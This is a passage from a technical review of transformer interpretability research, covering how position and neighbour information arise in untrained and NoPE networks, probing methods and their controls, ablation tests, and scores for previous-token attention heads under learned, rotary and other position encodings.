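Random attention and feed-forward layers can therefore support all four computations if training finds suitable embeddings, but performance depends heavily on width. With only 16 components, the networks with random inner layers reached 1.3% on modular addition and 26.6% on decimal addition, against 97.2% and 67.5% for fully trained networks of the same width. A wide random network probably contains many different computations, and training the embeddings can select a useful one.

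These networks were not NoPE, so their success doesn't show that the order created by the causal mask is useful. The last column of the table is more direct evidence, because the position vectors there stay random and any ordered position information has to come from the mask. Accuracy falls to 48.5% on decimal addition, which requires matching digits ten places apart, but barely drops on retrieval, where each value directly follows its marker. A NoPE version of the reversal experiment would better test what the mask alone provides.

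Hidden states in these networks also vary mostly along a few directions. Zhong and Andreas report that on decimal addition, ten directions accounted for 87% of the variance in the second layer of the fully trained network and 64% in the one with random inner layers. If the networks of Zuo and colleagues are similar, a few directions would largely determine the cosines between their hidden states, so order information in the hundreds of other directions would hardly affect the adjacency score.

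Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that when the inner layers were random, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. They attribute the drop to the hidden states of different tokens becoming more alike with each layer. The near-perfect adjacency scores in the later layers of untrained networks would not reveal such a problem, because the scores ignore how much the cosines differ.

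Dong, Noci and colleagues also froze smaller parts of the network. In one version, they froze only the query and key matrices and trained everything else. In another, they gave each head a fixed table of random attention weights that did not depend on the tokens at all:

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
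| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |

A transformer can learn addition with attention that mixes information between positions in some fixed way, provided the rest of the network can learn to use the mixture, but retrieval needs attention that depends on the tokens. This may help explain why training on addition changed the adjacency profile least in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, although addition's short prompts are an equally plausible reason.

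Order in the hidden states before training also doesn't guarantee that attention will quickly learn to use it. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, measured how strongly changes to the starting weights would push attention heads toward the directly preceding token. The effect was much weaker in NoPE language models than in those with rotary encoding, and the gap grew with depth.

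Embedding-only training fails on tasks that require storing a lot of information. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks to memorise random associations. The fully trained networks learned 80.5% of them, while those with random inner layers learned 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a network with random inner layers and a width of 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with a width of 32.

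Zhong and Andreas do not settle whether full training gradually refines the mechanisms available at the start or builds different ones. Zuo and colleagues' layer profiles are compatible with both. Layer 3 of the reversal network, for example, scores 0.99 before and after training, but very different attention weights can produce the same ranking of similarities.

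## Probing hidden states for position

The adjacency score can miss order information if stronger information about content hides it. A probe trained to predict a token's index can detect absolute position even if the hidden states at nearby positions aren't similar.

### Building a probe

Researchers first freeze the network so that the experiment cannot add position information to it. They run it on many sequences and record the hidden state at every position and layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer to predict a token's index from its hidden state alone. Finally, they test the probes on new sequences and report the average error in positions. A probe with no information about position does best by guessing the middle every time, which gives an average error of a quarter of the sequence length, or 256 for 1,024 tokens and 8 for 32 tokens.

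A probe's type limits what it can detect. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's components, so it cannot measure the vector's length, which depends on their squares. If attention outputs shrink along the sequence but point in random directions, a linear probe will not find position, while a probe with a hidden layer still can.

The test sequences should also differ from the training sequences in content. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a careful design for probing a related quantity, an item's place in a list of 20 objects and boxes. The probes were trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 others, and the objects changed places between prompts, so an object's identity did not predict its place.

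### When the probe learns the answer by itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

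Hewitt and Liang predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. As a baseline, they also used an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings:

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
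| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost any labelling. Accuracy on the untrained network is within a percentage point of accuracy on the trained one, so a high score is weak evidence of what ELMo learned. Comparing layers by accuracy can also be misleading. ELMo's first layer scores slightly higher than its second, perhaps only because words are easier to recognise in the first.

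Control tasks also have a weakness, which is the assumption that success with random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption and reports 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective.

Position probes need a different control. If a probe treats 1,024 positions as unordered classes, giving each position a random label only renames the classes, so the probe would learn the random labels exactly as easily as the real ones. Such labels are therefore useful for detecting when position confounds a probe for another property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to check whether such probes succeed only by recovering where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from.

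Two other checks are more informative for position probes. Testing a probe on tokens it wasn't trained on shows whether it depends on particular content, and probing an untrained network shows how much position information the architecture provides.

### Position in a large NoPE language model

The later probes of NoPE networks build on *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* by Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022). They trained 24-layer language models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with and without position encodings. For each layer, they trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict which of the 1,024 positions a token occupied.

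The probe did no better than chance on the NoPE model's token embeddings, as expected. The model became position-aware within four layers, and by the middle layers the probe predicted positions about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. All the models lost much of their position information in the final layers. The NoPE probe was more accurate early in the sequence than late, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the variance curve flattening at later positions.

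The late decline resembles the one in the adjacency scores of trained networks. The early layers differ, since the adjacency score is already high at layer 1. One reason may be that neighbouring positions in the longer sequences can be too similar for a probe to tell apart but still be in the right order for the adjacency score.

Haviv and colleagues describe position information as something the model acquires, but their study has no untrained network as a baseline.

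### A frozen network with random weights

Chi and colleagues provided that baseline. They froze an untrained 12-layer NoPE network and replaced its token embeddings with fresh random vectors, so the input contained no words, repeated tokens or familiar sequences. They trained a two-layer ReLU probe on sequences of 512 vectors and averaged the results over five seeds.

In this random network, the probe beat the baseline error of 128 positions, and its error fell as the number of layers grew. Absolute position can therefore be decoded without language or training. In the trained models of Haviv and colleagues, however, the probe's error was higher in the last layers. Training may cause this late decline, as it does for the adjacency score, though the two studies used different networks and inputs.

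Why more layers help is less clear. Chi and colleagues suggest that the tiny variances in the lowest layer make the probe hard to train. If so, probe accuracy rises with depth partly because the probe becomes easier to fit, not because the hidden states contain more information about position, and rescaling them before probing could remove that part of the rise. Untrained feed-forward layers may also push all hidden states toward a common direction. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the other components, so this direction would make up a larger share of the hidden state at later positions. A probe could then read position from a single direction in deeper layers. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

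### Three inputs for the same probe

Zuo and colleagues compared what a probe could do with three different inputs from their NoPE networks:

- the full hidden state
- its variance, a single number
- its cosine similarity to the hidden state at the last position, also a single number

The probe had four layers, and each input string had 32 tokens. To prevent memorisation, Zuo and colleagues trained the probe on random digits from 5 to 9 and tested it on random digits from 0 to 4. They measured the error and the correlation between predicted and true positions.

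Cosine similarity gave the best predictions at almost every layer, before and after training. The full hidden state gave a higher correlation than variance did from layer 2 to layer 6 in trained networks, but it did worst of all in untrained networks. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the only position information in untrained networks is relative, not absolute, and comes from causal attention.

### Why the two untrained networks seem to disagree

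This conclusion appears to contradict the result of Chi and colleagues, who decoded absolute position from full hidden states in an untrained network. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Chi and colleagues | Zuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Random vectors, all different | Random digits, five kinds per string |
| Length | 512 | 32 |
| Test data | Same kind as the training data | Digits absent from the training data |
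| Probe training data | Up to 160,000 sequences | 1,600 samples |

The change of digits is probably the most important difference. In an untrained network, the vectors for different digits are nearly at right angles. Ignoring the feed-forward layers, the hidden states are combinations of the vectors for digits 5 to 9 in the training strings and 0 to 4 in the test strings. The training data therefore contain very little in the directions of the test vectors, and barely constrain how the probe responds to them.

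The variance and the cosine don't have this problem, because each is a single number that means roughly the same thing whichever digits are in the string. The test therefore puts only the full hidden state at a disadvantage.

The position information is probably not missing from the hidden state, because variance can be calculated from that state and so can't contain more information than it does. If the probe does better with the variance, it must have failed to learn a rule that works for new digits. The two studies are then compatible, since position can be decoded from an untrained network when the training and test inputs are alike, but a rule learned from some digits may not work for others.

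In the same test on the trained networks, a probe trained on the digits 5 to 9 predicted positions among the digits 0 to 4 better from the full hidden state than from the variance, so some of the position information takes the same form for both groups of digits. Training might have produced a position signal that doesn't depend on content, or it might just have made the digits' embeddings more alike, which would help any rule learned on one group work on the other.

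Repeated digits help to explain why variance does poorly. With five orthogonal value vectors of length 1 and equal attention weights, the expected squared length of the average at position m is

0.2 + 0.8/m

The mean squared length falls only from 0.25 at position 16 to 0.225 at position 32, which is less than the typical variation between strings at position 16, about 0.03. If all the tokens were different, the mean would halve over the same distance. Chi and colleagues used vectors that never repeat, which is the most favourable case for inferring position from variance.

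### What the last position gives away

Cosine similarity has an advantage that makes its success hard to interpret. The probe receives a comparison with the last position, and every string has 32 tokens. In the idealised case of equal attention and orthogonal values, the cosine between position j and the last position n is √(j/n), so

j = n × cosine²

The cosine gives only the fraction of the string that has passed. The probe can convert this fraction into a position because n is fixed at 32. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to position 16 in a 32-token string, but it would correspond to position 11 in a 22-token string.

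The network cannot compute this feature at position 16, because the causal mask blocks access to position 32. Only the last position can compare itself with all the others. That comparison could be useful on the reversal task, where the network starts its answer at the final equals sign. But an attention head compares queries with keys, which need not preserve the cosines between hidden states.

So the result shows that similarities between hidden states contain a good deal of position information, but not that the network can access it in this form. Varying the string length would show how much the probe gains from a fixed endpoint. Alternatively, the probe could use the cosine to the first position, which every later position can access. In the idealised case this cosine is 1/√j, which gives the index j but not the length. A fairer test of the full hidden state would also give the probe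 the last position's hidden state, so that both inputs contain the endpoint.

Zuo and colleagues infer that neither the cosine nor the variance is likely to be the whole explanation. Their networks can reach 100% accuracy on tasks that depend on position, but the probe can't predict position perfectly from either signal.

### Probing for the neighbouring token

Testing for neighbour identity requires a different probe, trained to predict which token is next to the current one. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) uses an early version, probing each word in sentences of a fixed form for information about the others. For example, it tests what information the vector at "questioned" contains about the lawyer in "The lawyer questioned the judge". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that BERT's hidden states contain enough information to recover tokens up to three places away, though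 much less reliably than the token at the same position.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of two Llama language models, with separate probes for the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. On ordinary text, information about the previous token faded gradually with depth, but it dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name or a word split into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole, for example when "Star" and "Wars" become the name of a film.

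Such probes need a baseline, because a token's neighbour can often be guessed from the token alone, as "Star" can from "Wars". Probing the embeddings at layer 0, as Feucht and colleagues also did, shows how accurate such guesses are, since those vectors contain no information about the context.

Random digits remove this problem, and theory gives part of the answer for NoPE networks. At layer 1, a hidden state depends only on the current token and the collection of tokens so far, not on their order. The 3 in "rev(1234)=" therefore has the same hidden state at layer 1 as the 3 in "rev(2134)=". If both prompts are equally likely, no probe can identify the digit before the 3 more than half the time. At the fourth of four different digits, the limit is a third. These limits hold before and after training, yet the adjacency score at layer 1 is high in both cases, so a strong adjacency pattern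 can exist where a probe cannot reliably identify the neighbour. Probing layer 2 and above for the preceding digit would show where that information first appears, but Zuo and colleagues probed only for position.

### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the hidden states, but only an intervention such as an ablation can show whether the network uses it.

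Chi and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether a network uses positional information, because their random network performs no task. Zuo and colleagues probe trained networks that do perform tasks, but they do not intervene in them.

Haviv and colleagues tested a smaller NoPE model trained on Wikipedia text. They chose a random token in each of 100 sequences, shuffled the tokens before it and measured how well the model predicted the chosen token. Shuffling removed most of the model's ability to predict, raising the average loss from about 4 to about 11. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of about 267,000 words would give a loss of about 12.5.

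Haviv and colleagues take the shuffling result as evidence that the model uses the position information it acquires. The result is strong evidence that the model uses order, but not that it uses the absolute position the probes found. Shuffling also separates words from their neighbours and usually changes the last word before the target, so a model that relied only on neighbour identity would fail too.

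They also trained masked language models, which predict hidden words from the context on both sides and have no causal mask. Perplexity was 147 without position encodings and about 4 with any of three encodings. This shows that the task requires order information and supports the view that NoPE models get theirs from the causal mask, but it doesn't show which kind of order information a causal model uses.

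The language model results provide some evidence against a simple link between decodable position and performance. The ALiBi model had the lowest perplexity, 12.51 against 13.10 for NoPE, although the probes decoded less absolute position information from it.

A more direct test is to remove the position information. When Dong, Li and colleagues did this to their NoPE language model, it predicted text less well, which suggests that the model uses that information.

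Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affected attention scores in Llama-3.2-1B, whose rotary encoding depends only on distance. They used a probe to find the direction in the hidden states that best predicted position. Removing that direction reduced the effect of absolute position by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%. The direction therefore mattered little to the attention scores.

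The network may still use position despite this result. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many directions, so others may still carry it after one is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the general caution in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Training a new probe after the removal would show whether position is still decodable.

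A transformer may not use information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply a bracket was nested, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection. However, changes to the queries and keys suggested that depth helps direct this attention, so the lack of an accuracy drop after removing depth information doesn't prove that depth is irrelevant.

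Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained networks to write a number N in another base B and output the digit at place D. Linear probes recovered the intermediate results of the standard formula, such as N divided by a power of B, and in some cases did nearly as well before training. They then replaced the information the output positions received from D's position with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the two prompts differed only in D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. If they differed only in N or B, the answer never changed. The output positions were therefore using only D from that position, although its hidden states also contained the intermediate results.

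A network can also use the position that a probe decodes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The relevant position is the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this number with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of its variation.

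Gurnee and colleagues then found that the average hidden states for different counts formed a curve, mostly within six dimensions. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The linear probe had found the right quantity but had not shown that its representation is curved. Earlier probing attempts had made little progress because, in hindsight, the researchers were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

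*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the identity of neighbouring tokens. In its prompts, A comes directly before B, C comes directly before D, and the correct answer after a final A is B. The experiment changes the token before B, records the update that a layer then adds at B, and inserts that update into the original run. If the model's preference for B over D weakens, the hidden state at B must carry information about the token before it that the model later uses. The paper concludes that this information links an early local step to the later retrieval of B.

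One could run a similar experiment on the reversal networks by swapping the average position vectors of the 2 and the 3 in "rev(1234)=" at a chosen layer and leaving the rest of their hidden states unchanged. If the network then output "4231" instead of "4321", it would be using those vectors to order the digits. If the output stayed the same, the order would have to come from something else, such as information about each digit's neighbour.

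## Scoring attention to the previous token

A previous-token head can carry information about the 2 in "rev(1234)=" to the hidden state at the 3. The previous-token score measures how closely an attention head resembles a previous-token head. It uses attention weights, whereas the adjacency score and the probes use hidden states.

### The score and its variants

Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. In a table with one row per position, the weights on the preceding position lie just below the diagonal. The previous-token score is their average over a sequence of n tokens:

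S₁ = (A₂,₁ + A₃,₂ + … + Aₙ,ₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

If the second, third and fourth tokens of a four-token sequence attend to the token before them with weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the head's score is the average, 0.7. Researchers usually average over many sequences as well.

The lag-k score does the same for the position k steps back, averaging n − k entries. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the average slash score, because high weights at a fixed lag form a slanted line in the table. A next-token score uses the entries just above the diagonal. It is useful only for networks without a causal mask, such as BERT, because the mask sets those entries to 0.

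Measuring attention at several lags prevents some heads from being misclassified. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a head in a two-layer model that, given only position vectors as input, puts about 0.59 of its attention two positions back and 0.28 one position back. Someone who measured only the previous-token score would mistake this for a weak previous-token head.

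In the reversal task, the lag changes with each output digit. At the equals sign in "rev(1234)=", position 10, the next digit to output is the 4 from position 8, a lag of 2. The lags for the remaining digits are 4, 6 and 8. A head could fetch every digit by attending at these lags and still have a previous-token score near 0. The network could also solve the task with a previous-token head that copies each digit's identity to the digit after it. After outputting the 3, the network would attend to the 3 in the prompt and retrieve the identity of the digit before it, 2. A high previous-token score within the prompt would be evidence for this method.

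### The baseline before training

In an untrained network, attention is nearly uniform, so position i gives its predecessor a weight of about 1/i. The expected score is the mean of 1/i from position 2 to position n:

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1)

| Number of tokens | 10 | 20 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under uniform attention | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.0014 |

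A score of 0.14 is therefore what an untrained head gets on 20 tokens, but 12 times what it gets on 512.

Dividing by the baseline doesn't make scores from different lengths comparable either. A head that gives the preceding position 20 times the weight of any other position scores 0.69 on 20 tokens and 0.13 on 512. The same preference is therefore 5 times the baseline at the shorter length and 11 times at the longer one. The head's score on 512 tokens is also slightly below that of a uniform head on 20. The simplest solution is to compare heads on sequences of the same length.

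The baseline also depends on the lag. On 20 tokens, uniform attention scores 0.18 at lag 0, 0.14 at lag 1, 0.12 at lag 2 and 0.09 at lag 5. Short lags score higher only because their averages include more of the early rows, where each weight is large, though the pattern looks like a recency bias. Averaging every lag over the same late rows removes the difference.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu instead divides the weight on the preceding position by the weight on other positions, which recovers the factor of 20 at either length. The formula in the paper actually divides by the uniform weight, but a score calculated that way could not exceed 255 on the 256-token sequences. The reported scores reach 81,792, so Xu must have used the measured weight on the other positions.

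Such a ratio exaggerates differences between strong heads. If the denominator is the average over the 255 other positions, a ratio of 27,776 corresponds to an attention weight of 0.991, and 81,792 to 0.997. Xu's threshold for a previous-token head, a ratio of 100, corresponds to a weight of only 0.28.

The start of the sequence needs separate treatment because trained language models attend heavily to the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019) found in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that the first token received 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. At position 2, the first token is also the previous token, so a head that always attends to the first token scores 1 there. This adds 0.05 to its average on a 20-token sequence. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by excluding all entries that involve the first four positions.

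### Separating position from content

On ordinary text, a head can attend to the previous token because of what the token is. Vig and Belinkov compared each head's attention with the grammatical links between words. Head 11 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small matched these links best, with 42% of its attention on linked words. But this head simply attends to the previous token, which has a 42% chance of being linked to the current one. (The literature usually calls this head L4H11, counting blocks from 0.)

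Vig and Belinkov could tell that the head follows position because its attention hardly changed between sentences. Their variability measure is the average absolute difference between each attention weight and its mean across sentences, scaled to between 0 and 1. This head's value was 0.004, the lowest in the model. But low variability alone does not identify a previous-token head, because a head with uniform attention also varies little.

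Sequences of random tokens test more directly whether a head attends by position, because on average only position distinguishes the preceding token. In Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues looked for heads that scored at least 0.1 at lags 0 to 4 on 500 long texts cut to 6,000 tokens. A score of 0.1 at lag 1 is about 70 times the uniform baseline. On random tokens, most of the heads they found kept at least half their score, and many scored higher than on text.

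Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. Their test shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the prompt, but all three models were already trained, so the test cannot show that the architecture produces the pattern without training.

Scoring heads on random tokens can also miss those that use adjacency only in certain contexts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to track line width but also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe and to the start of the sequence otherwise. Both heads distinguish the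 neighbouring position from others, but would have low average scores.

### Where previous-token heads sit

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, scored all 192 heads of a 24-layer language model on 64-token passages. Three heads scored between 0.948 and 0.971, where uniform attention would give 0.059. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model whose strongest previous-token head puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding position. These and other examples occur at various depths:

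| Model | Layer of the head | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 5 | Variability 0.004 | Vig and Belinkov |
| GPT-2-style model, 12 layers | 7 | Ratio 27,776 | Xu |
| Pythia 160M, 12 layers | 4 | Ratio 81,792 | Xu |
| Pythia 410M, 24 layers | 6 | Ratio 23,634 | Xu |
| 114M-parameter model, 24 layers | 3, 4 and 11 | Scores 0.948, 0.971 and 0.953 | S and colleagues |
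| 67M-parameter model, 4 layers | 2 | Score about 0.6 | Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | Visible in attention plots | Barbero and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | Score of at least 0.1 | Cheng and colleagues |

Most of these heads are in the first half of their network, but their layer varies. S and colleagues write that previous-token heads form in the early layers, although their second-strongest head is in layer 11. The pattern can also occur late, as in the layer 22 head of Qwen2.5-7B.

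Xu notes that each of three models has exactly one head with an extreme ratio. The ratio scale may partly explain this, because raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the ratio by ten. The top three heads in S and colleagues' work have similar scores. Xu's method classifies nine heads in the GPT-2-style model as previous-token heads.

Scoring heads one at a time can also miss how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues split the query and key matrices of one layer into simpler parts. They found a query part and a key part, both active at nearly every token, that together raise attention to recent positions in several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect. The heads also seem to read mostly different components of the previous token's hidden state, so several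 heads with moderate scores may together copy more of its information than one head could.

### How position vectors identify the previous token

The learned position vectors of GPT-2 small lie on a smooth curve, roughly a helix, so a query that looks for position i − 1 by pointing toward its vector also matches neighbouring positions almost as well. On a circle of radius 1 with steps of 0.1 radians, for example, the query's dot product would be 1 with the target vector and cos 0.1, or about 0.995, with the vector one step away.

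A query that points along the curve separates neighbours much better, because its dot product changes by about 0.1 per step on the same circle, 20 times as much. The scores rise toward later positions, and the causal mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would still score highest, so the head also needs to lower the score of tokens that resemble it, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

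Early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 3 and 4, lower the score of similar tokens. A weakness of this method is that it also lowers the previous token's score if the same token occurs twice in a row. Head 11 in layer 5 instead raises the score of the preceding position itself, using information that earlier heads have written to the residual stream.

The causal mask contributes position information even in this model. Giving each group of ten consecutive positions the same averaged vector at layer 0 barely changes the attention of the main previous-token heads. Early heads that average over all preceding tokens restore the finer order, much as similar heads create it in a NoPE network.

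The two-layer model with the look-back-two head also has a previous-token head in its first block, and this one does seem to target the preceding position directly. With only position vectors as input, its attention score is highest at that position, and the scores at the current position and two steps back are lower and about equal. Adding the token embeddings flattens the peak, and those two positions each receive about 0.07 of the attention.

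### How rotary encoding identifies the previous token

Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys in pairs of components. Consider one pair that turns by θ per token. If the query pair has angle α before rotation, it has angle α + iθ at position i. A key pair with angle β has angle β + jθ at position j. If r is the product of their lengths, their dot product is

r cos(α − β + (i − j)θ)

A head can make this largest at a lag of 1 by setting β = α + θ, so that the key starts one step ahead of the query. The score is then

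r cos((i − j − 1)θ)

which equals r when j = i − 1. Barbero and colleagues use this construction to prove that a rotary head can put a weight as close to 1 as desired on the previous token, for sequences up to any fixed length.

How well a pair separates neighbouring positions depends on its speed. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, turning at between 1 and about 0.0001 radians per token. With r = 1, three of them give these scores:

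| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair, θ = 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Second-fastest pair, θ = 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.29 | −0.94 | −0.84 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Slowest pair, θ ≈ 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slowest pair gives these positions almost the same score. The fastest pair separates immediate neighbours well, but its score at lag 7 is almost the same as at lag 1, because the six radians between them are nearly a full turn. Adding pairs with different speeds weakens such false peaks, since they fall at different lags.

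Barbero and colleagues found that most heads in Gemma 7B mainly use the slow pairs, but the previous-token head in layer 1 relies on the fastest ones. They could consistently identify heads that attend purely by position by looking for large queries and keys in the fast pairs.

The construction also requires the angles α and β to be about the same for every token, because otherwise a token's content would shift the peak. Cheng and colleagues found this in trained models. Before rotation, the queries or keys in the heads they selected pointed in nearly the same direction for all tokens, with a single direction accounting for more than 90% of their squared length on average. The attention score is then a sum of cosines that depends almost entirely on lag. Fast and medium pairs contributed most to its peaks.

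Random starting weights lack this alignment, so rotary encoding has no effect on average before training. Uniform attention is therefore the right baseline for an untrained rotary network too.

### Other encodings, and none

The T5 bias makes attention to the previous token easy to learn, because the network can learn a large bias for a distance of 1. ALiBi makes it harder, because its penalty is always smaller for the current token than for the previous one. If each additional token of distance multiplies the attention weight by x, the previous token's share in a long sequence is x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25. A higher score requires queries and keys that suppress the current token. ALiBi also applies its penalty before training, so its untrained baseline is not uniform.

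A head in the first block of a NoPE network cannot be a reliable previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start token followed by two copies of another token. The copies have identical keys, so the last position must give them equal attention weights, at most half each.

A more general limit applies when all tokens are random and independent. In the first block, keys depend only on the tokens, so every earlier position gets the same weight on average. Position i can therefore give its predecessor an average weight of at most 1/(i − 1), however the network was trained. For 20 tokens, this limits the score to 0.19, compared with 0.14 for uniform attention.

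Heads in later blocks have no such limit, because their inputs already contain order information from the mask. Barbero and colleagues say that their proof covers only a head in isolation. Several blocks together can attend to the preceding token, as the earlier construction does with the help of a count.

### Comparing NoPE attention with other encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues studied which encoding a trained NoPE network most resembles. They used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice and run left" that a network translates into sequences of actions. They gave the same examples to networks with different encodings and compared the attention weights in each layer.

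Their measure of distance between two heads was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. They averaged it over all positions. For two networks A and B, the distance at a layer was the smallest value among all pairs of heads:

D(A, B) = minimum of D(P, Q) over heads P in A and Q in B

As a baseline, Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared two NoPE networks trained from different random seeds. NoPE attention was most similar to attention in the network with the T5 bias and least similar to attention in the networks with sinusoidal vectors and rotary encoding. This held across layers and sequence lengths. The researchers take this as a sign that NoPE networks learn something like a relative position encoding.

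Using the minimum distance across pairs of heads makes this evidence weaker, because one similar pair is enough to produce a small distance. If each network has 12 heads in a layer, there are 144 pairs. Two networks that each have one head with uniform attention would have a distance of 0, even if the other 11 heads attended to the previous token in one network and to the first token in the other. Matching the heads one-to-one and averaging their distances would avoid this problem. Lag scores for the matched heads would also show whether the similarity is related to adjacency.

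### Attention weight is not influence

The standard objection to all attention scores is that a large weight need not have a large effect. A head sums value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5. Later layers may also not use what the head writes. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that attend strongly to the first token consistently had little effect on the model's performance. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes in its review of this debate that people can deliberately manipulate attention-based explanations.

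Xu tests the influence of selected heads directly by setting their output to zero and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. The GPT-2-style model had to complete a repeated pair of random tokens, predicting B after a second A if "A B" occurred earlier. Accuracy was 16.1% with all heads in place, 10.6% without six random heads and 0.85% without the six heads Xu selected.

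Three of the six selected heads were previous-token heads, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Removing any one of the other three, which attend directly to B, lowered it by 5 to 10 points. Completing such pairs normally depends on previous-token heads too, so other heads may have compensated for the removed one.

Xu found this kind of redundancy in a 51-million-parameter model that had to retrieve a code word. The intact model's accuracy was 84%. Removing any one of four important heads left accuracy between 60% and 83%, but removing all four reduced it to 15%. A small effect from removing a single head is therefore weak evidence that the information the head carries is unimportant.

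### Layer profiles from attribution

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) use layer conductance instead of attention weights. This method gradually changes the input from zero vectors to the real embeddings and adds up how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through each hidden state. They applied it to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B.

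To separate position from content, they moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared at every position. They then measured the share of importance at the last two positions, which would be 0.2 if all positions mattered equally. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers and rose with depth in all four models. In the final layer, nearly all the importance was at the last position. The profiles for normal and scrambled text correlated above 0.99. As with the random-token scores, the preference for recent positions seems to depend little on meaning.

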